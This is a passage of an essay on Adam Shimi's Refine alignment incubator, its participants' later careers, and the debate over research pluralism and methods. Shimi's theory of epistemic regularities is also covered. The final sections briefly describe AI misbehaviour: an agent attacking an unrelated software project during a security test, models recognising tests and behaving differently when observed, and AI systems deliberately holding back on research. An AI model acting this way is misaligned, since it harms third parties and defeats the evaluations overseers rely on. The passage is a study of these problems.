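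Shimi admitted that the teaching had mostly consisted of feedback and discussions of epistemological vigilance and "unbounded atomic optimization", Shimi's own framing of the alignment problem. Shimi would now begin with explicit exercises, an early attempt to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment, and a broad survey of existing work. With a better grasp of the problem, participants would have needed less help making their ideas relevant to it.

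This part of the diagnosis undermines some of Shimi's original reasoning. Shimi set up Refine to keep newcomers from absorbing a mentor's picture of the problem, but then largely taught them Shimi's own. The proposed tour would show them several pictures, which is better, but it would also bring back some of the preparation that Shimi had called unnecessary in July. A newcomer who knows little of the field may have unusual ideas but be unable to tell which matter for alignment. Shimi seems to have underestimated this trade-off, and selecting participants more carefully would not remove it.

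Shimi also doubted that creating new researchers had been the right goal. It leaves the hardest questions, what needs doing to solve alignment and who is suited to doing it, to the trainees. Shimi thought this might be sensible for someone with plenty of time or no ideas of their own. But Shimi had a plan to work on these questions with Conjecture's epistemology team, and also claimed to be worse at field-building than almost every field-builder Shimi knew.

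That was a reasonable way for Shimi to choose between two jobs, but it doesn't show that the target was wrong. The case for trying many approaches depends on nobody knowing in advance which one will work. If that is right, having several independent people work on the question is part of the method, and Shimi's epistemology team was one more uncertain attempt. The team had little to show so far, since Conjecture had just concluded that its work had mostly pointed at the hard problem.

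### How much 0 out of 5 proves

Refine tested whether three months of feedback would produce new agendas. Pluralism is a claim about what new agendas would be worth if people had them, so the score isn't evidence against it. Repeated failures to find any might eventually suggest that few good ones are left, but one cohort of five is far too small to show that.

The pilot's score of zero is only weak evidence against this way of pursuing pluralism. If each of the five participants had an independent one-in-ten chance of developing a radically different agenda, all five would still fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With a one-in-five chance each, they would all fail 33% of the time. The chance of a zero score falls below 5% only if each participant's chance of success is above about 45%, which seems higher than anyone had reason to expect. When a reader of the post-mortem asked for figures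 from similar programs, Shimi knew of none, so there was nothing to compare the score with.

The deadline is the biggest problem. A commenter who had discussed Refine with Shimi later called its timescale clearly too short, and thought it a bit harsh to count only new directions as successes. Even if the organisers did everything right, the commenter expected very few new directions and thought most successes would be variations on existing approaches. MATS Research, which trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Some said three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If employers can't identify independent researchers that quickly, a new agenda probably can't be recognised that quickly either.

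Shimi had also raised the standard for success. In April, the goal was for each participant to leave with a new research idea worth another six months of work and promising enough to fund. The two participants pursuing their own ideas in November may have come close to that. They scored zero because Shimi counted only radically different agendas in the post-mortem.

### The participants since 2022

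Leake came closest to the original target. In *Orthogonal* (2023), Leake announced a non-profit of the same name for *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are. Its main agenda was QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", which aims to define a mathematical goal that would still be safe if a superintelligent system pursued it. It does this by referring to the answer a person would have given if they had received a different question. Leake and Persson then wrote out most of the critical details as mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. QACI is a distinctive proposal, but agent foundations was already an established approach, and Orthogonal largely shared the view of AI risk held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long worked on agent foundations. Whether QACI counts as radically different depends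 on how broadly one defines the categories.

Gietelink Oldenziel has mostly built institutions. One is Timaeus, a research organisation that its founders began planning in June 2023. Gietelink Oldenziel took charge of its strategy and outreach. Since 2024, Gietelink Oldenziel has also announced a series of conferences on theoretical alignment, a forthcoming alignment journal and, in 2026, an intensive course and fellowships run by Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel has also co-written research papers, including one from 2024 on how transformers, the networks behind language models, represent beliefs about the process that generates their data. Timaeus's agenda is unusual for the field, but Gietelink Oldenziel points out that its mathematical framework comes from Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician outside the field.

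Bricman moved into testing AI systems at a company called Straumli AI. A public test of dangerous knowledge normally includes the dangerous answers, so Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing each answer as a *hash*, a string of characters that is easy to compute from the answer but very hard to turn back into it. A developer can hash a model's answer and check whether the two strings match. This works only if the answer has one exact form and is hard enough to guess that nobody can find it by hashing every likely answer. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for a project led by Bricman to measure how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks (*Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*).

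Chin, who had spent over a decade as a reservoir engineer in the oil and gas industry, went into AI governance and became a founding member of the AI Standards Lab. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), which Chin co-wrote, lists ways general-purpose AI can cause harm, and measures against them, for people who write safety standards. Another of its six authors is Koen Holtman, who had told Shimi in 2021 that alignment researchers were neglecting engineering.

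Linsefors has worked on *superposition*, the way neural networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons. In one project, Linsefors and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand so that the networks memorised labels for pairs of tokens. The number of facts these networks could store grew roughly in proportion to their size, as it does in trained networks of the same design. Linsefors has also helped run AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join research projects.

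Shimi's expectation has therefore held up well. All five have published research, built organisations or done both, and at least three still had new work or posts in 2025 or 2026. But Shimi had chosen them for resourcefulness, and two already knew the field well, so they might have done much the same without Refine, and there is no comparison with rejected applicants to test this. The clearest public link to Refine is in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Chin Ze Shen*, which says that he explored there how AI safety relates to technical engineering safety, but his ten years of managing risk in the oil industry would explain that interest at least as well.

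### Should newcomers look for their own agendas?

Shimi ended Refine partly because SERI MATS was doing well. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had started this program to pair aspiring alignment researchers with established mentors, who in 2022 included Hubinger and Wentworth. In July, Shimi had called it an "accelerated PhD" that pushed people towards existing agendas. Refine was meant to avoid that, so SERI MATS was a strange replacement for it.

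A commenter on *What I Learned Running Refine* raised the same difficulty. SERI MATS matched each newcomer with a mentor, did not emphasise radically different agendas, and recruited almost entirely from communities close to AI safety. Shimi replied that the SERI MATS organisers had received some of Refine's ideas, including a reading list on how messy scientific progress has been, and were giving participants a broader view of the field. Shimi thought the program would still lack mainly outreach to very different kinds of people. Shimi added that most such programs were new or did not exist when Refine was conceived, and that people outside America had nothing to join in person. A participant in the SERI MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds.

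In 2023, a critic of SERI MATS quoted Shimi's call for far more approaches and argued that five to seven, or even fewer, would be best given limited people and time. The critic thought that each sound approach captures part of what humans value and that three or four together would capture nearly all of it, so researchers should develop the ones that already had momentum. A SERI MATS organiser disagreed in part, seeing some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms. The critic's argument depends on the assumption that the existing approaches fail in different places. If they share a flaw, such as the assumptions Shimi warned about in 2022, having several of them won't correct it.

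The argument resumed in 2024 in the comments on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a report about hiring, written by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS (the program's name by then). One commenter argued that newcomers could help most with ideas outside the existing approaches, but that money and attention steered them away. A co-author replied that MATS's choice of projects showed it mostly disagreed, and that newcomers pursuing such ideas would find few mentors, jobs or grants. Another commenter objected that what a program chooses under financial pressure is poor evidence of what it thinks best. If 10,000 people worked on interpretability and ten on agent foundations, nearly all the jobs would be in interpretability, but that would not make it the more promising subject.

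The co-author had a good reason not to send individuals down a path with no support, but that doesn't justify the field leaving it unsupported. Demand may also be changing. In the 2025 interviews, organisations still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas, but most of the technical organisations expected people who create new paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work.

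Later programs have partly filled the gap. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, has come closest to the outreach Shimi wanted. Teixeira, a former member of Shimi's epistemology team, became its co-director for research. But Shimi noted in 2022 that PIBBSS had trouble reaching the social sciences, and it did not necessarily aim to create new approaches.

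AFFINE, a month-long residential seminar that first ran in 2026, addresses the pressure to produce results. Its organisers thought that programs lasting a few months push people to accept an existing framing of the problem, because nothing else yields visible work in time. They asked their thirty participants for no output and had them teach each other, with support from mentors including Linsefors and Kosoy. At first, participants suspected they would be judged on output anyway and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. A month after the seminar, they rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. Like the results of Refine's survey, this rating reflects participants' own impressions, and it is too early to know whether any of them will develop a new agenda.

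Neither AFFINE nor Iliad has done much about the shortage of linguists and sociologists. Most AFFINE participants had a background in science, engineering or mathematics. Iliad, which Gietelink Oldenziel helps to run, selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength.

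## What became of the ideas after 2022?

LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists "History and philosophy of alignment" as one of Conjecture's original research directions. At least two of the three members of the company's 2022 epistemology team have since left. Teixeira went to PIBBSS, and Shimi went to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. It is unclear when the team stopped working together.

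Shimi published a verdict on Refine but does not seem to have published one on the epistemology work as a whole. Wentworth once asked for something similar about an earlier project on what it means for a system to have a goal, including what Shimi had done right and wrong in method. Shimi had said that writing about that project would probably take only a bit of rereading, but does not seem to have answered Wentworth.

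### From research to campaigning

In October 2024 Shimi published *The Compendium*, a guide to why advanced AI could cause human extinction, with Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Conjecture head Connor Leahy and ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti. Miotti later credited only Leahy, Alfour and himself, but the announcement lists all five, and Shimi answered readers' comments for the group. Shimi said that several people found part of the argument too thin, and that very technical readers made this complaint much more often than others. He defended the prologue's confrontational tone as deliberate.

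ControlAI's *About Us* lists Shimi as a policy researcher but gives no starting date. The organisation drafts bills, briefs politicians and runs media campaigns. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, it aims to prevent extinction by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. Miotti thinks any plan to build such a system safely requires a global ban first, and leaves open whether anyone should try to build one afterwards.

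In 2021 Shimi had worried that researchers might get only one attempt with a sufficiently dangerous system. A ban would stop anyone from making that attempt, so it could protect people even if alignment research made no progress. It would also give researchers more time, but no new way to find out whether a proposed solution works.

### Why any method works

Shimi also started a blog, first about epistemology and then, under the name *For Methods*, about methods in every field, with alignment as one example among many. Shimi explained that methods were now the subject, and that epistemology mattered only as far as it helped to explain them. The first large project compared how biologists, historical linguists and scholars of old manuscripts reconstruct family trees. Shimi's forum profile still gave Conjecture as employer after the blog's change of name.

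The blog's name is a reply to *Against Method* (1975), in which the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that no rule of scientific method holds in all circumstances except "anything goes". Shimi agrees that no single simple method underlies all of science, but thinks a general theory could still explain why each method works where it does. This extends a complaint from Shimi's *No One Size Fit All Epistemic Strategy* (2022), which credited Feyerabend, Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn with real contributions but said that none of them considered that a strategy might work in one field and fail in another.

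The theory begins with a puzzle that Shimi took from *Physics Avoidance* (2017), by the philosopher Mark Wilson. Predicting exactly how a bridge will behave would require simulating more variables than any supercomputer could handle, let alone a person. Wilson thinks philosophers often overestimate people's powers of inference, and he asks how people who can calculate so little manage to solve even easy problems.

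Wilson answers that they find ways to avoid the calculation, which he calls physics avoidance. An engineer can describe a steel beam with a handful of numbers and ignore the positions of its atoms. This works only because a few numbers capture steel's behavior well. Shimi calls this an *epistemic regularity*, a property of a subject that makes a method's shortcut work.

Cooking is Shimi's everyday example in *My model of epistemology*. A cook with thirty ingredients could choose five of them in 142,506 ways, before deciding on quantities. Nobody searches through them all, because a few familiar combinations can be adapted to many dishes. The cook can also treat taste as roughly a matter of sour, bitter, sweet, salty and umami, and can follow what happens to the food by eye, without any chemistry. Precise quantities seldom matter, so a cook can season a soup by tasting it. Baking lacks this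 last regularity, so a cook who measures a cake as loosely as a soup will probably spoil it.

Shimi thinks that physicists' methods often fail elsewhere for the same reason. Physics has an unusually large supply of regularities, and other fields lack many of them:

| Regularity | In physics | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeability | One electron can stand in for another | People are often not interchangeable |
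| Simple functions | A formula is usually a polynomial, an exponential or something similar | Generative AI models use billions of parameters |
| Stability | An experiment on a gas does not change the gas laws | Economic interventions alter the economy |
| Independence from models | A theory about gases has no effect on gases | People who learn a theory in economics may change how they behave |

In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021), Shimi asked what could replace the usual methods of science when the object of study did not exist. The later answer, which recasts the question, is that a method transfers to alignment only if the regularities it relies on are present there too. Four of the six assumptions in Shimi's 2022 list fit this scheme well, because boundedness, relaxed ergodicity, closedness and the Newtonian assumption all describe how the thing under study behaves.

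Direct access and iteration fit the theory less well, because they describe the researcher's position. This poor fit matters because alignment was special in that the systems it needed to study didn't exist yet. Someone who knows every regularity a method relies on still can't check whether a future system will have them. The theory may explain why a method fails on such a system, but it can't by itself predict the failure.

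One way round this, Shimi suggests, is to build the regularities in. Designers of programming languages, for example, restrict what programmers can write so that software can check a program without running it. This is very close to the approach Koen Holtman recommended in 2021, which Shimi had dismissed partly for being too slow. The later theory doesn't resolve that objection, but under it Holtman's approach counts as one way to produce knowledge about systems that don't exist yet.

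Shimi also distinguishes predicting what a system will do from building one that works. Some regularities help only with building. Shimi's examples are generative AI and the Apollo program, whose engineers could predict less than one might imagine, but tested extensively and did not run into the worst possible situations. The distinction helps explain how AI companies can make more capable systems without knowing what those systems will do. Safety depends much more on prediction, at least of the worst failures, and the shortcuts seem to be missing there.

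### From citrus to vitamin C

The history of scurvy best shows what Shimi wants from the theory. *A Methodologist's Apology* takes the example from a talk by the software engineer Jimmy Koppel. In the 18th century James Lind showed by experiment that citrus fruit cures the disease, and by the end of the century the Royal Navy was giving its sailors lemon juice. In the 19th century people replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy came back. Crews on polar voyages were dying of it as late as 1910.

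"Eat citrus" was good advice against scurvy, but only with odd exceptions. People had to use lemons rather than limes, and they could not boil the juice or store it in copper. "Get vitamin C" explains all the exceptions. Koppel calls the earlier kind of rule *citrus advice*, and Shimi thinks most advice about method is like this. A theory of regularities would instead state what a method needs, and people could use that to design new methods for new problems.

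The comparison also shows that the theory still lacks a catalogue of regularities and a way to test for each, which it needs to be useful in general. Chemists can measure the vitamin C in a lime without waiting to see whether a sailor recovers. But if someone identifies a regularity only by noticing that a method worked, it is circular to explain the method's success by that regularity. Some of Shimi's examples avoid this problem, since one can check whether people change their behaviour after learning a theory before using that theory to make predictions.

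In *A Methodologist's Apology*, Shimi admits to being "far from a full theory of regularities" and to not studying methodology full-time. *My model of epistemology* calls a detailed list of known regularities the biggest missing piece. Shimi had tried to write that list several times but gave up because of its size. Shimi also has little to offer yet on the limits of human thought, or on how people turn regularities into notation and tools.

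In the same essay, Shimi makes their harshest judgment on the field, that alignment "has made next to no progress in ten years". It appears in a list of failures, between nutrition science and the poor understanding of how language models work inside. Shimi offers no evidence for it and doesn't say what would count as progress. The judgment is easy to defend if progress means a method that would reliably align a superintelligent system, because nobody has one, but it is much too strong if progress includes knowing more about how AI systems misbehave. Any such decade would include Shimi's own program, but Shimi doesn't single it out, so the remark is not the missing verdict on the program.

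### Who took up the question?

The 2021 essay reached some of its intended readers. Wentworth cited it in a guide to independent alignment research, as did the announcement of the PIBBSS fellowship, and both were written for people entering the field. But nobody seems to have continued the series of epistemic analyses or started turning them into the cookbook of strategies Shimi had hoped for.

The subject came back because AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the work of alignment, which means people will have to judge research they did not produce. One writer on LessWrong complained that discussions of this plan leave out *metascience*, the study of how science works and how to improve it. Most proposals have one person checking one result, whereas scientists check each other's work collectively. The writer suggested borrowing from Byzantine fault tolerance, a set of techniques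 that let a group of computers reach agreement even if some of them fail or send false messages. These techniques come from distributed computing, the subject of Shimi's doctorate.

Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols work only if the number of faulty members stays below a limit. In the standard case, a group of four computers can tolerate one faulty member. A hundred copies of the same AI model may all make the same mistake, and then adding more copies doesn't help. The proposal therefore depends on finding reviewers that fail in different ways, much as Refine depended on finding researchers who thought differently.

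One respondent to the complaint said that people who are very interested in philosophy of science tend to have confusing views and are rarely useful to talk to. The respondent thought better of metascience researchers, but found that few of them focused on AI. Shimi's program had evidently not made the study of method a normal part of alignment research.

A 2025 debate further examined how people could check such work. A philosopher who was cautiously hopeful about automating alignment research called part of it conceptual, meaning that neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in judging it. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it doesn't meet this definition because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. The philosopher expected testable alignment research to be about as easy to automate as biology or physics, unless the AI systems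 deliberately held back. Conceptual research worried him more, because people have a poor record of judging philosophy and forecasts of the distant future.

A critic replied that conceptual mistakes are common in ordinary science too. For example, some sources say that nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical messengers in about 1 millisecond, and others say about 10. Repeating both experiments would give the same two numbers. The critic thought that the shorter figure measured how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between two cells, and that researchers had assumed it was being reabsorbed. A strict empiricist might never discover this and would conclude that biology is messy.

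The measurement was sound, but an unstated step between it and the conclusion was wrong. Shimi's epistemic analyses were designed to catch this kind of mistake. The philosopher could fairly answer that once somebody suspected the mistake, an experiment could probably confirm it.

The critic's next point was harder to answer. People can usually check an AI system's report that a paper has overlooked something, but they can't easily check a report that nothing is missing. Another participant suggested settling for less, such as a system that mentions every problem it detects, or one that overlooks no more than human researchers do. The philosopher added that developers who want AI systems to do other kinds of science face the same difficulty and have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

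Epistemic analysis has the same weakness as the AI reviewer. Shimi's list of ways to attack the power-seeking theorems was useful, but it left out the assumption that a trained system optimises a goal at all, which Turner later made central. Writing out the steps of an argument makes hidden assumptions easier to find, but does not guarantee that anyone will find them all.

### Does the disease exist now?

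*On Solving Problems Before They Appear* concerned problems with a technology that did not exist yet, human-level or transformative AI. Whether the best systems of 2026 qualify depends on the definition, but researchers can now experiment on capable AI agents, some of which misbehave in tests.

Suppose an agent in a security test attacks a software project that nobody asked it to touch. It may have done so because it thought the target was fictional. To test this explanation, researchers can replay the scenario and tell the agent that the project belongs to a real, unrelated person. If the explanation is right, the agent should attack less often.

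That is "model, predict, test", the strategy Shimi said was not available in its usual form. One such result would not be conclusive, because the model might not believe what it was told, but researchers could test that with another experiment. They can also rerun the same model from the same starting point as often as they like, which no psychologist can do with a person. In this respect, AI systems have a regularity Shimi found missing in the social sciences.

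Researchers can also ask the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful. If the model answers yes but attacks anyway, they have observed something like Bostrom's gap between understanding and caring, and can measure how the gap changes from one model to the next. They can study the gap directly, and with some iteration, without waiting for a catastrophe.

Such experiments may be unreliable because AI models sometimes recognise a test. If a new model attacks less often than an older one, it may be safer, or it may only be better at noticing when someone is testing it. A gas doesn't behave differently because a physicist is measuring it, and most experimental methods assume the same of whatever they study. If this assumption stops holding for AI systems as they become more capable, researchers will learn less from access to them when that access matters most.

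A model may also do no harm in a test only because it isn't capable enough. That is a good reason to expect little harm from that model, but not from a more capable successor with the same aims.

Shimi's premise no longer holds as written, but a narrower version does. Nobody can yet experiment on a system that could defeat all attempts to correct it. But researchers can now practise the inference they will need by predicting from one generation of models how the next will misbehave, and then checking. This gives them a record of where such predictions fail. In Shimi's comparison with the brains of ancestral species, researchers now get a new species every few months, each closer to the one they care about.

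One of Shimi's favourite examples, from historical linguistics, is an inference across a gap of this kind. In the late 19th century, Ferdinand de Saussure and others concluded from patterns in known languages that their common ancestor had contained sounds that survived in none of them. Many scholars thought this was wild conjecture until the discovery of Hittite, an ancient language that preserved traces of those sounds. The linguists could safely wait for such evidence because nothing terrible would have happened if Saussure had been wrong.
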